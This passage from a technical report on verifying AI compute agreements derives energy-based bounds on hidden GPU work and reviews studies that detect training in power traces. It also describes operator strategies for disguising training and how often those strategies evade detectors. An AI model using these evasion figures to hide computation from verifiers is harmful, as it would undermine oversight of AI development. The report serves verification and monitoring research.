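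The derivation starts by dividing the metered energy into three parts:

total energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead

Overhead is the energy the machine would use without doing any computing. The verifier sees only the total energy, and should raise an alarm if it exceeds the highest plausible total for the declared work. That limit is the declared number of operations times the highest plausible energy per operation, plus the highest plausible overhead. A low total isn't suspicious, because hidden work can only add energy.

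Now suppose the declared work actually used less energy than the verifier had to allow for, and the overhead was also at the low end of its range. The unused allowance could have powered hidden computing without triggering the alarm. Dividing it by the lowest energy that a hidden operation could need gives the most hidden operations the energy budget permits:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in declared energy + uncertainty in overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

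To turn this into a share of capacity, Kimpson and colleagues divide by the number of operations the machine could perform in the declared format if it ran at peak speed for the whole period. Let *h* be the share of that capacity taken up by the declared work. The energy limit is then a straight line:

energy limit = *s* × *h* + *b*

Here *s* is the range in energy per declared operation divided by the lowest energy per hidden operation, and *b* is the energy that uncertain overhead could free for hidden work, converted into a share of capacity in the same way. The energy limit rises with *h* because more declared work leaves the verifier uncertain about more energy.

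Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work occupies at least a share *h* of the period, so at most 1 − *h* is free. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, it can do more in that time. The ratio of the two formats' peak speeds is γ:

capacity limit = γ × (1 − *h*)

Both limits apply, so the bound is whichever is smaller. At low levels of declared use the energy limit is smaller, and at high levels there is too little free time. The worst case is where the two lines cross:

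*h* = (γ − *b*) ÷ (*s* + γ)

worst-case bound = γ(*s* + *b*) ÷ (*s* + γ)

### Working through the A100 figures

Kimpson and colleagues measured the lowest energy per hidden operation by adding extra multiplications to a fixed ten-second test and recording how much the energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have given too high a figure, because the total includes energy the chip would have used anyway. In 8-bit format, each extra operation added 0.53 picojoules, and they used 0.51 to allow for statistical error.

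The A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations a second doubles to 624 trillion in 8-bit format. This supplies the remaining numbers:

*s* = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

*b* = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

γ = 624 ÷ 312 = 2

worst-case bound = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, at *h* ≈ 42%

In one second at 42% declared use, the chip performs about 131 trillion declared operations. The verifier has to accept that these might use 287 joules, although they might use only 144. That leaves 143 joules unexplained, and uncertain idle power adds another 41. At 0.51 picojoules each, 184 joules could power about 361 trillion hidden operations, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity. The chip has just enough time to run them in 8-bit format in the remaining 58% of the second.

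The table shows the two limits at other levels of declared use.

| Declared use | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden-compute bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 70% | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The bound can exceed 1 without the chip exceeding its physical limits, because capacity is counted in the declared format and the hidden work may use a format that runs twice as fast. If the hidden work also has to be 16-bit, the worst case falls to 0.66. If a chip ran some format four times as fast as the declared one, γ would be 4 and the bound could be even higher.

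The bound counts every operation the chip executes. Training software often repeats calculations because that is quicker than storing their results, so, as Baker and colleagues stress, the chip executes more operations than the training method requires. An agreement whose limit counts only the required operations would need a further conversion from executed to required operations.

Ordinary training runs come close to the worst case. A chip would have no room for hidden work if its declared work used 100% of its peak speed, but real jobs run slower. Training typically achieves 40% to 50% of peak, and at 40% the bound is 1.11. In an honest training run, the chip spends much of its apparently free time waiting for data or for other chips. A verifier can't tell from the energy total whether the chip was waiting or doing something else.

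The 0% row matters for any agreement that lets operators leave unused machines switched on. Even when the operator declares no work, the verifier doesn't know which idle state the chip should be in. The resulting 41.2-watt range could power about 81 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second, or 26% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. A machine that is fully shut down draws no power, so this uncertainty doesn't arise.

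### What additional access is worth

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far the bound falls as the verifier learns more. Each row in the table below keeps everything from the rows above it and adds either a right that an agreement could grant or an assumption about what the operator is doing.

| The verifier's position | Right or assumption | Remaining uncertainty (worst-case bound) |
|---|---|---|
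| Reads a trusted meter and confirms the declared work's number format | Right | 1.16 |
| Also observes the chip's clock speed and where its data are stored | Right, but not yet possible | No figure |
| Also re-runs the declared work on its own hardware | Right | 0.34 |
| Also assumes that hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as a measured AI workload | Assumption | 0.071 |
| Also assumes that the chip was in use throughout, so its idle power was not that of a cold chip | Assumption | 0.059 |

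Re-running the declared work lets the verifier measure the energy per operation for the actual job and data, instead of allowing for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Some error remains because the verifier's chips won't use exactly as much energy as the operator's. The bound of 0.34 assumes a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation. When the researchers repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%, which would give a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. They had no measurements across different types of hardware, where a difference of 0.2 picojoules would give a bound of about 0.54.

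The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the original job ran. Without it, the voltage is unknown, and the energy measured on the verifier's hardware could be off by a factor of about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the bound would then stay at around 1, so re-running the work would add almost nothing to the format check. They suggest that the chip might one day report its clock speed in a form the verifier can trust, that a site could lock its clocks as policy, or that an antenna near the rack could pick up the clock's signal. None of these methods is ready for use, so a verifier today would remain near the top of the table even with a very accurate meter.

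The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from a higher estimate of the energy each hidden operation uses, not from access. The original figure of 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation came from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. For a more realistic figure, the researchers measured one layer of a working language model, Pythia-6.9B, processing real text in 8-bit format. Each added operation used 2.54 or 3.21 picojoules in the two configurations they tested. With a minimum of about 2.5 picojoules, the same unexplained energy can support only a fifth as many hidden operations.

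This is a reasonable estimate for hidden work that resembles the test. But the verifier can't inspect hidden work to check this, and other useful computation might need less energy. Kimpson and colleagues present the result as a case study and say it is not a minimum for useful computing in general. The 0.059 at the bottom of the table depends on the same assumption. If the verifier re-ran the declared work and made only the assumption about idle power, the bound would be 0.28.

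They also consider a verifier who assumes that hidden work is 16-bit, on the grounds that nobody could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. This gives the 0.66 mentioned earlier, or 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. The assumption is more plausible for the A100 than for newer chips that support 8-bit training.

Overhead accounts for 0.040 of the 0.059 uncertainty left at the bottom of the table. A trusted on-site measurement of overhead could reduce the bound to 0.030.

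Even a small bound can leave room for a lot of computing at a large site. The 100 MW site in the earlier example has 59,500 H100 chips. If the A100 results held there, which nobody has shown, the hidden work could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about eight weeks at a bound of 0.34, or in about eleven months at 0.059. The lower bound would make a short secret project much harder but would not rule out a longer one.

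### How close the ceiling is to the truth

The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound, and hiding that much may not be possible. In a test by Kimpson and colleagues on a real A100, hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity passed the energy check. The declared work used 21.6% of capacity, for which the formula gives a bound of 0.72. The run that used the most energy was less than 1% below the alarm level. If the measurements and the two assumptions hold, the worst case for a verifier with a trusted meter and a confirmed number format is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

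The amount missed is probably below the top of that range. The calculation assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead all use their lowest energy at the same time, which perhaps no real job can achieve. It also uses the chip's published peak speeds, which put 8-bit work at twice the speed of 16-bit work. In the researchers' own tests, 8-bit work ran only 1.25 times as fast. Using the measured speeds would lower the ceiling to 0.91.

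The bound could also be higher because the researchers measured the declared work's energy range while the chip's control system kept the clock within about 3% of a constant speed. An operator can usually choose the clock speed, and so the voltage, which would widen that range. However wide the range became, the capacity limit would still keep the bound below 2 for this pair of formats.

The energy figures also come from the chips' own counters, which a verifier in a real agreement would not trust. The counters are acceptable in a laboratory where nobody is cheating, but they also have technical problems. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, 2023) found that the built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25% of the running time, so it would miss even large differences in power during the other 75%. By checking against an external meter, Yang reduced the error in energy measurements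 by an average of 35%, and by up to 65%.

It isn't clear whether the A100's energy counter has the same gaps as its power sensor. Kimpson and colleagues filled most of their measurement periods with about a second and a half of steady, repeated work. This should limit any error from gaps, because a steady load gives much the same reading whenever the sensor samples it. They found no published accuracy figure for the A100's counter, and the 5% tolerance they allowed comes from NVIDIA's documentation for much older products.

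The analysis also uses only total energy. If an operator could freely change the energy per operation at any moment, the shape of the power trace would tell a verifier nothing more about the amount of computing than the total does. Real chips can change their power and clock speed only so quickly, so a verifier who modelled those limits could probably tighten the bound.

### What a site meter adds to the error

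All of these figures are for one chip, while a realistic agreement might rely on a meter for a whole building. Baker and colleagues write that a verifier would like to calculate total computing by multiplying the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per joule and adding up the results over time, but they warn that there is no simple way to do this. A chip may run at anywhere from below 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, and its efficiency depends on the work, the cooling and the wear on the hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3, temperature changes made its training speed vary by 1–2% over the day.

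If the meter covers only the AI chips, the main unknown is their efficiency. With a site meter, the verifier also has to estimate and subtract the power used by everything else, and each estimate adds error. This widens the range of possible overhead, which increases *b* in the hidden-compute bound.

Estimates of computing based on power use can depend heavily on where the power is measured. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated that a kilowatt-hour served 10,000 typical text prompts to Google's Gemini assistant under a narrow method that mainly counts the energy used by active AI chips. The figure fell to 4,167 when they included the host machines' processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and the site's cooling and power losses. A verifier who applied the narrow figure to a site meter's reading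 would overestimate the number of prompts by a factor of 2.4.

Cooling and power losses were only a small part of that difference, since Google's PUE was about 1.1. The rest came from other computing equipment and idle machines, so a verifier can't correct a site reading with the PUE alone. Elsworth and colleagues could separate these uses because they had power measurements from individual machines and records of when each machine was idle and which jobs it ran. An outside verifier would have to get that information from the operator whose account it is checking.

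Even a modest error in the PUE is serious at this scale. If the 100 MW site has a PUE somewhere between 1.15 and 1.25, its computing equipment receives between 80 and 87 MW. The 7 MW difference could power about 5,000 more H100s. Spread across the site's 59,500 chips, it is about 117 watts per chip, nearly three times the idle-power range measured on the A100, although the H100 is a more powerful chip.

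A separate meter on the supply to the computing equipment would remove most of the error from cooling. It would still leave the losses inside the racks, which could range from 12% to 17%, based on figures from Mughees and colleagues.

Some errors shrink when a meter covers many machines. If one card naturally idles a few watts above average and another a few watts below, the differences largely cancel across thousands of cards. Deliberate choices by the operator need not cancel, because the operator can make the same choice on every machine and can also decide how to divide the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues say that how to extend their formula to a whole facility is an open question. They expect the bound to increase for an external reading because it includes cooling and conversion losses. In their other paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, they say that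 claims about what an external sensor would pick up remain predictions until someone measures power at the chips and the meter at the same time.

Moving the meters closer to the chips would reduce the error but would be considerably harder in practice. Baker and colleagues estimate that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre. Measuring each chip precisely might mean redesigning the servers to fit a device between each of thousands of chips and its power supply.

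## Telling training from inference in a power trace

A power trace may show what kind of computing a site did even if it reveals little about how much, because power use in large training runs has a once-a-second rhythm that inference usually lacks. Three studies from 2026 tried to identify training from differences like this, using measurements from a GPU's power cable, from inside the chip and from a simulated site meter.

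### The rhythm of a training run

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In each iteration, the chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass) and then make the changes (the optimiser update). A large run divides the examples among thousands of chips. They have to combine their results before the next iteration can begin, so they all calculate and wait at the same times.

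*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) describes the power draw during training as a square wave, because GPUs run near their power limit while calculating and fall almost to idle while exchanging results. According to *EasyRider*, a site might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while exchanging results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) assumes a much smaller drop of about 30%.

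The cycle's length depends on the model, batch size and hardware. The paper on resonance gives a range of 0.2 to 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, while *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives 0.05 to 1 Hz. Grid monitoring reports cited by Ko and Zhu link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz.

When a chip trains a model alone, its power draw has only a faint rhythm because it doesn't have to wait for other chips. In Kimpson and colleagues' measurements, the training cycle changed a single A100's power by about 0.4%. The largest runs should therefore produce the clearest rhythm at a site meter, and these are the runs that the parties to an agreement would most want to detect.

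Inference also has phases. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes GPUs shifting rapidly between prefill (processing the user's prompt, which takes a lot of power), decode (generating the answer, which takes less) and idling. But users send requests at irregular times, and the software adds and removes requests at every step, so the pattern keeps changing. Separate servers also don't wait for one another. If 100 servers fluctuate independently, their combined swing is only about 10 times that of one server, whereas for 100 servers training in step it is 100 times that of one server.

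The power trace of an inference site isn't necessarily smooth. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* reports pronounced dips in power during some runs in which one server was given a large batch of prompts. These dips were intermittent, though, and training is easier to recognise by the regularity of its power swings than by their size.

### A current probe on one GPU

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used their current probe to record 930 five-second traces from one NVIDIA H200, at about 10 million readings a second. The GPU ran 17 openly available language models, each in three kinds of training and in inference, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and scientific calculations.

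The classifier first separates AI work from other work, then separates training from inference. It uses 30 features of the power trace, most of which describe how the fluctuations are spread across frequencies. On models that were not in its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common answer.

The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip's power dips briefly because it spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. This dip occurs within a single chip and is separate from the rhythm of a whole cluster. Detection was still about 95% accurate with 38,000 readings a second instead of 10 million, but even the lower rate is thousands of times faster than that of a realistic site meter.

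The inference recordings covered prompt processing but not answer generation, so the 97% may not hold for a real chatbot service. Gargiulo and Kulp also tested only one card. They acknowledge that a verifier would need physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

### Counters inside the chip

A verifier could instead use the sensors already built into each chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters covering power, temperature, clock speeds, memory, data traffic and how busy the chip was. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200.

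Using 30-second windows, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It recognised 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training. It was also more than 99% accurate on a GPU model left out of its own training data.

Readings taken once a second can't capture a pattern that repeats every second, so the classifier presumably relies on slower patterns and on the non-power counters. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become more important as operators learn to disguise the other signals. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text. This is a physical constraint, but a verifier can't apply it directly without knowing how much text the chip processed.

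As with chip logs, the larger problem is whether the verifier can trust the data. The 98.2% figure applies only if the verifier has tamper-resistant counters, an authenticated connection to them and secure monitoring software.

An external meter can also detect activity that the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari measured one desktop computer's power use at the wall socket as well. During ordinary AI and scientific work, everything other than the GPU drew 68–80 watts. Some attempts to disguise training raised this to 180–230 watts because they made the CPU work much harder.

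### Following the rhythm at a site meter

Kimpson and colleagues, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a site meter in simulation because they had no real site data. The training half of their simulation comes from Ko and Zhu, who took its settings from published measurements. Kimpson's team built the inference half from descriptions of how serving systems work and have not checked it against real traces.

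In the simulation, one large training run uses 90% of the AI power. Eight smaller jobs share the rest, some training new models and others fine-tuning existing ones (training them further). The detector has to distinguish this site from one where inference replaces the large run and the smaller jobs continue.

A simple test would look for a strong signal at one fixed frequency, but the rhythm of a real run drifts. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating GPU or congested cable can slow the whole run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint, wandering tone. It has four steps:

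1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, and compare each with the frame's median. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the frequency's contrast.
3. Find the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The path gains the contrast of each frequency it passes through, and loses one point for every step to a neighbouring frequency between frames.
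4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score is above a threshold that only 1% of traces without the large run exceed.

The score is:

score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps) ÷ number of frames

A frequency ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 2.3, so the path can move two steps to reach it and still gain 0.3 points. Such gains recur frame after frame when the trace has a real rhythm, but rarely in random noise. In one example, a trace of inference alone scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

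The detector caught every simulated training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% with no drift but only 59% when the rhythm drifted by 0.1 Hz. By estimate, an ideal test that knew the exact statistics of both simulated workloads would catch every run, so a better detector could improve little on these results under the same conditions.

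| Measuring point | Study | Readings per second | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cable of one GPU | Gargiulo and Kulp | About 10 million | 930 recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Counters inside the chip | Rahman and Tajdari | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Site meter | Kimpson and colleagues | 20 in the main tests | Simulated traces | At least 96% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate |

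The percentages don't show which method is best. Accuracy counts both missed training and false alarms, whereas the site-meter result is the share of training detected at a fixed false-alarm rate. The site-meter test was also easier in one respect, because the detector had to recognise only one large run, which dominated the load.

### The slowest meter that works

A meter usually reports average power over a short period. If that period is as long as the training cycle, the rhythm disappears. Suppose a site draws 35 MW for 0.6 seconds and then 7 MW for 0.4 seconds, over and over. Any one-second period contains exactly 0.6 seconds of the first and 0.4 seconds of the second, so the average is always the same:

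(35 × 0.6) + (7 × 0.4) = 23.8 MW

The meter would show a constant 23.8 MW. Half-second averages would range from 12.6 to 35 MW, depending on when each half-second began, so the rhythm would still be visible.

For a smooth swing of *f* cycles per second and an averaging time of *τ* seconds, the share of the swing that remains is:

remaining share = |sin(π*fτ*) ÷ (π*fτ*)|

| Averaging time | 0.5 Hz cycle | 1 Hz cycle | 1.5 Hz cycle |
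|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.5 seconds | 90% | 64% | 30% |
| 1 second | 64% | 0% | 21% |

Kimpson and colleagues' simulations are consistent with this calculation. The detection rate was 94% with half-second averages and 32% with one-second averages. The runs still detected with one-second averages probably had longer cycles.

The meter also has to take readings often enough. One instantaneous reading a second would measure a one-second cycle at the same point every time, so the power would again look constant. Two readings per cycle are the usual minimum. In the simulations, detection was close to 100% at two readings a second but only 33% at one. The meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second.

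Two readings a second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes. Without a filter, a cycle faster than 1 Hz shows up in the readings as a slower one, which the detector can still find. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole range.

A billing meter is far too slow for this. A 15-minute interval covers about 900 one-second cycles, which average out almost completely. Even the fastest rack readings in the Nebius trials, one every twenty seconds, would be too slow. A verifier needs a separate meter to detect training this way, though not an especially advanced one.

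### What concealment costs

All three studies also tested their detectors against operators who tried to disguise training. The detectors still caught most of the disguised training, but they were less reliable against disguises that were new to them.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%, so a run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of them, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested. Under the fourth, it caught 48–88%, depending on the model. Adding a test for the dip in power during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The added test caused no new false alarms on the main recordings, but the researchers had set its threshold to ensure that.

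Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises and then retrained the classifier. It caught every disguise it had been trained on, and an average of 92.2% when the disguise was new. It did worst against disguises designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, catching between 43% and 87%. Its detection rate was at least 99.6% for training on several GPUs at once. That result is more relevant to an agreement because large runs always use many chips, although the tests used at most eight.

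Kimpson and colleagues tried eight strategies at 46 settings at the simulated site meter, and the detector caught at least 95% of training windows at 43 of those settings. The most effective strategy hid 73% of five-minute observations. It required 93% more computing to reach the same result because the model learned less from the same amount of work, although the chips ran no slower. The 49-day training run in the earlier example would take about 95 days with this strategy. A related strategy hid 55% of observations and required 267% more computing.

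These figures come from a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody has tested whether they would be similar for a frontier model. Careful tuning reduced the 93% to 81%, so a well-resourced operator might reduce it further.

A real training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can combine many observations. For each one, Kimpson and colleagues calculated *p*, roughly the share of training-free observations with an equal or higher score, and turned it into a weight:

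weight = 1 ÷ (2√*p*)

They multiplied the weights together and raised an alarm if the product passed 1,000. An observation in the top 1% has a weight of 5, so five of them in a row would trigger an alarm after 25 minutes. More ordinary observations have weights below 1 and reduce the product. If the large run isn't taking place and the observations are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, however long the verifier watches.

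When runs used the strategy that hid 73% of observations, this test caught 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Within six hours, it caught every run that used the less effective strategy, which also had higher overhead.

Even with more time, this test would probably never have flagged 25 of the 26 runs that escaped (13% of the total), because the evidence in those runs wasn't growing on average. A company might not be willing to use nearly twice as much computing for a one-in-eight chance of escaping. A government that badly wanted the model might, but it would need either more chips or more time, and each would give the verifier a better chance of finding the training run by other methods.

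### False alarms and look-alike loads

Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study had quantified the false-positive rate of power-based training detection. Ansari considered power monitoring ready for coarse detection, but thought regulators would need such error rates before basing decisions on it.

Later papers have supplied some false-alarm rates. The 3.06% that Rahman and Tajdari reported in June comes from hardware measurements, but it relies on eight signals besides power. A day has 2,880 half-minute windows, so that rate would mean about 88 false alarms per chip per day if the errors were spread evenly. Kimpson and colleagues set their rate at 1% per five-minute observation, which would produce about three false alarms a day at one site, so they also developed the test that combines observations. That test raised three false alarms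 in 2,000 simulated days. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single H200, using a method that compares the current with recordings of declared work.

None of these rates was measured at the site meter of a working data centre. Kimpson and colleagues set their threshold using simulated inference, so the real rate could be much higher at a site whose inference behaves differently. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides raw GPU power traces from fine-tuning and inference, which could help improve the simulations, but they don't show what a site meter would record.

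Some loads will trigger the detector because they have the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five, including a repetitive non-AI program, a power controller that switches on and off, and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three decision rules that used more features than the original detector each labelled each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time. They gave these loads a training-like cycle on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common such mistakes would be.

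The A100's power management produces one such rhythm, a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, when the chip's load varies. This should be less of a problem at a large site, because the controllers on separate chips don't act in step. With 10,000 chips, their combined swing would be about 100 times that of one chip, compared with 10,000 times for synchronised training.

Ordinary inference could be harder to rule out. A company that evaluates a model on a large batch of questions may repeat the same operations at regular intervals, and so may a group of servers that only process prompts. A verifier could record each site's known rhythms and ignore them, but it would then miss any training at those frequencies.

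A faster meter would solve only part of this problem. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could distinguish many non-AI programs from training. But one of the simulated loads runs every step of training and then discards the result, so it would produce the same trace as real training at any sampling rate.

Permitted training is a more likely source of confusion. If an agreement allows small runs, the verifier needs to know how large a run is, and the rhythm doesn't show this. The energy total only loosely bounds the amount of computing. Several small jobs might even resemble one large one, since *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) proposes a way that jobs sharing a power limit could synchronize.

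### When batteries smooth the load

Grid operators have good reason to want the training rhythm removed. In 2019, a steam turbine in Florida caused an 18-minute oscillation of 200 MW that was still 50 MW when it reached New England, according to the paper on resonance. A large training site's power draw can swing at similar frequencies. *EasyRider* reports that some new data-centre projects have already been rejected over concerns about such instability.

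The *EasyRider* prototype is a rack power supply that smooths these swings. When the rack's power drops by 80%, the power drawn from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists other options, including smoothing by the GPUs, and describes possible grid-connection rules that would limit how much a site's demand can oscillate.

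A verifier therefore can't treat a flat trace as evidence that a site is running only inference or that its operator is hiding something. An honest company might install power-smoothing equipment because its utility requires it. In the simulations, removing half the power swing near the training frequency lowered the detection rate by no more than two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the swing near the middle of the frequency range lowered the rate to 45–63%. Kimpson and colleagues expect that storage large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the rhythm, but they didn't model this.

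They suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself. The second option works because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Either is practical if one battery system serves a building or a row of racks. If every rack has its own, the verifier needs meters inside the racks and loses the main advantage of a site meter. A single meter at the site boundary will probably become less useful for detecting training as grid-connection rules become stricter.

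### Training spread over many sites

An operator can also divide a training run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly do a large run, so verifiers might have to monitor even fairly small sites. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, 5,000 chips would draw about 8.4 MW, far less than the sites that satellite analysts focus on.

This doesn't necessarily remove the rhythm. Chips within each site would probably still work in step, and a meter there could detect the rhythm if training made up enough of the load. In one simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, all three decision rules caught every run even though unrelated work used half the power. But the rules targeted synchronous training with a cycle in the expected range. They were less consistent on a simulated run with much looser timing, catching it in 47–100% of traces.

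Even if each meter works, somebody has to combine the findings from different sites, because a site that appears to be doing a small, permitted run may be doing one part of a prohibited one. Cloud companies have a similar problem when a customer divides its work among several of them. Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's argument that such customers are detectable, but point out that detection depends on each company recognising the training on its own machines. Ansari notes that classification becomes less accurate when training is distributed across providers.

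### Reinforcement learning

The distinction between training and inference is less clear in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models after their initial training, particularly at reasoning. The model generates many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the operator updates the model to make good answers more likely.

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers, which is inference. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study of Olmo 3 32B, an open model. Turning it into a reasoning model used 17 times as much data-centre energy as producing the instruction-following version, largely because of the answers the model had to generate during training.

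A power trace of reinforcement learning could contain long periods of inference between shorter periods of training. If the operator used separate machines for the two tasks, a meter covering only the machines that generate answers might accurately record only inference, even though that inference was helping to create a more capable model. None of the three classification studies reported results for reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how often their detectors would recognise it.

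Better measurement would not completely solve this problem, because the same generated answer could go to a customer or be used in the next round of training. An agreement that restricts training would have to specify whether generating answers for training counts towards the limit. Scher and Thiergart focused on the initial training of models but acknowledged that future agreements might also need to cover later training and inference.

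## Checking a power trace against declared work

The detectors in the previous section test whether a trace looks like training, so an operator can try to evade them by disguising training as other work. If an agreement requires operators to declare all the work their machines run, the verifier can test whether the trace looks like the declared work. Hidden training then has to resemble the particular permitted work the operator declared, and the verifier doesn't have to guess how training might be disguised.

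Testing whether a trace shows training and testing whether it matches the declared work can flag different traces. An undeclared weather simulation isn't training, but it doesn't match the declaration, so only the second test would flag it. Only the first would flag a small training run that the operator has declared, since its trace should match.

A match still doesn't prove that the declared work took place, so the verifier may also need to re-run some of it.

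### Recording permitted work in advance

A verifier would have to train an ordinary classifier on its own chips and software, which might differ greatly from the operator's. Scher and Thiergart proposed an alternative to avoid this problem. An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code, confirms that the chips are running a permitted workload, and records their power use or network traffic at the same time as a reference. The inspector then loses access to the code and monitors only the power use or traffic. If the new measurements differ too much from the reference recording, the inspector can ask to see the code again.

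Even temporary access would expose some of a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with little contact with their home country. They also suggest limiting what inspectors see. Inspectors could make the recording with harmless questions, because a model should produce much the same readings whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. This is plausible but needs testing, because the matrix-multiplication experiments described earlier showed that changing only the data can change a chip's power use considerably.

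Scher and Thiergart left several questions open, including how much a workload's readings change over time and how narrowly an agreement would have to define each workload. In November 2026, Kimpson published an experiment that tried the approach with an off-chip sensor, having found no earlier experiment that had done so.

### Testing the check on one GPU

Kimpson used a single NVIDIA H200 GPU and a small language model with 168 million parameters. A current probe on the GPU's supply cable took about 200,000 readings a second during 62 runs totalling 23.4 hours. The declared work was generating answers, processing prompts and idling. In other runs, the GPU trained the model openly, trained it under five kinds of disguise, or did work unrelated to AI.

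The check has four steps:

1. Divide the recordings into five-second windows and calculate 25 features of each. The features describe the pattern of the current and ignore its overall size.
2. Fit a statistical model to 680 windows of declared work and nothing else.
3. Score another 340 windows of declared work, recorded on a different day, and set the threshold so that 5% of them score above it.
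4. Score the current continuously, with a new window starting every second, and raise an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

The statistical model is an isolation forest, a standard tool for finding unusual data. It consists of 500 decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data at a random value of a random feature. A window unlike the rest soon ends up alone, while an ordinary one takes many splits to separate. The usual formula turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

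score = 2<sup>−(average splits needed ÷ typical splits)</sup>

A window that takes the typical number of splits to separate scores 0.5. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629, so the check flags a window if the trees separate it in less than about two-thirds of the typical number.

On the test day, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of hidden training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, into declared inference. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of those 188, an alarm was already on when the episode started. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor had flagged few of the windows without training in those recordings. For the other 141, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds. An alarm needs three flagged windows that start a second apart, so the monitor could hardly have reacted faster.

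These episodes all used the same kind of disguise. Kimpson tested the other kinds on recordings from earlier days, and the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training.

The false-alarm rate mentioned earlier, one in 8.8 hours of declared work, is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare on a busy chip. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that time. The GPU generated answers for only 0.475 hours and never processed prompts as a separate task. The absence of alarms in so short a time is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day from one chip that was always generating answers.

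The scores of declared and undeclared work were also close together. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while windows of training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only because the first window of each answer-generation run scored unusually high.

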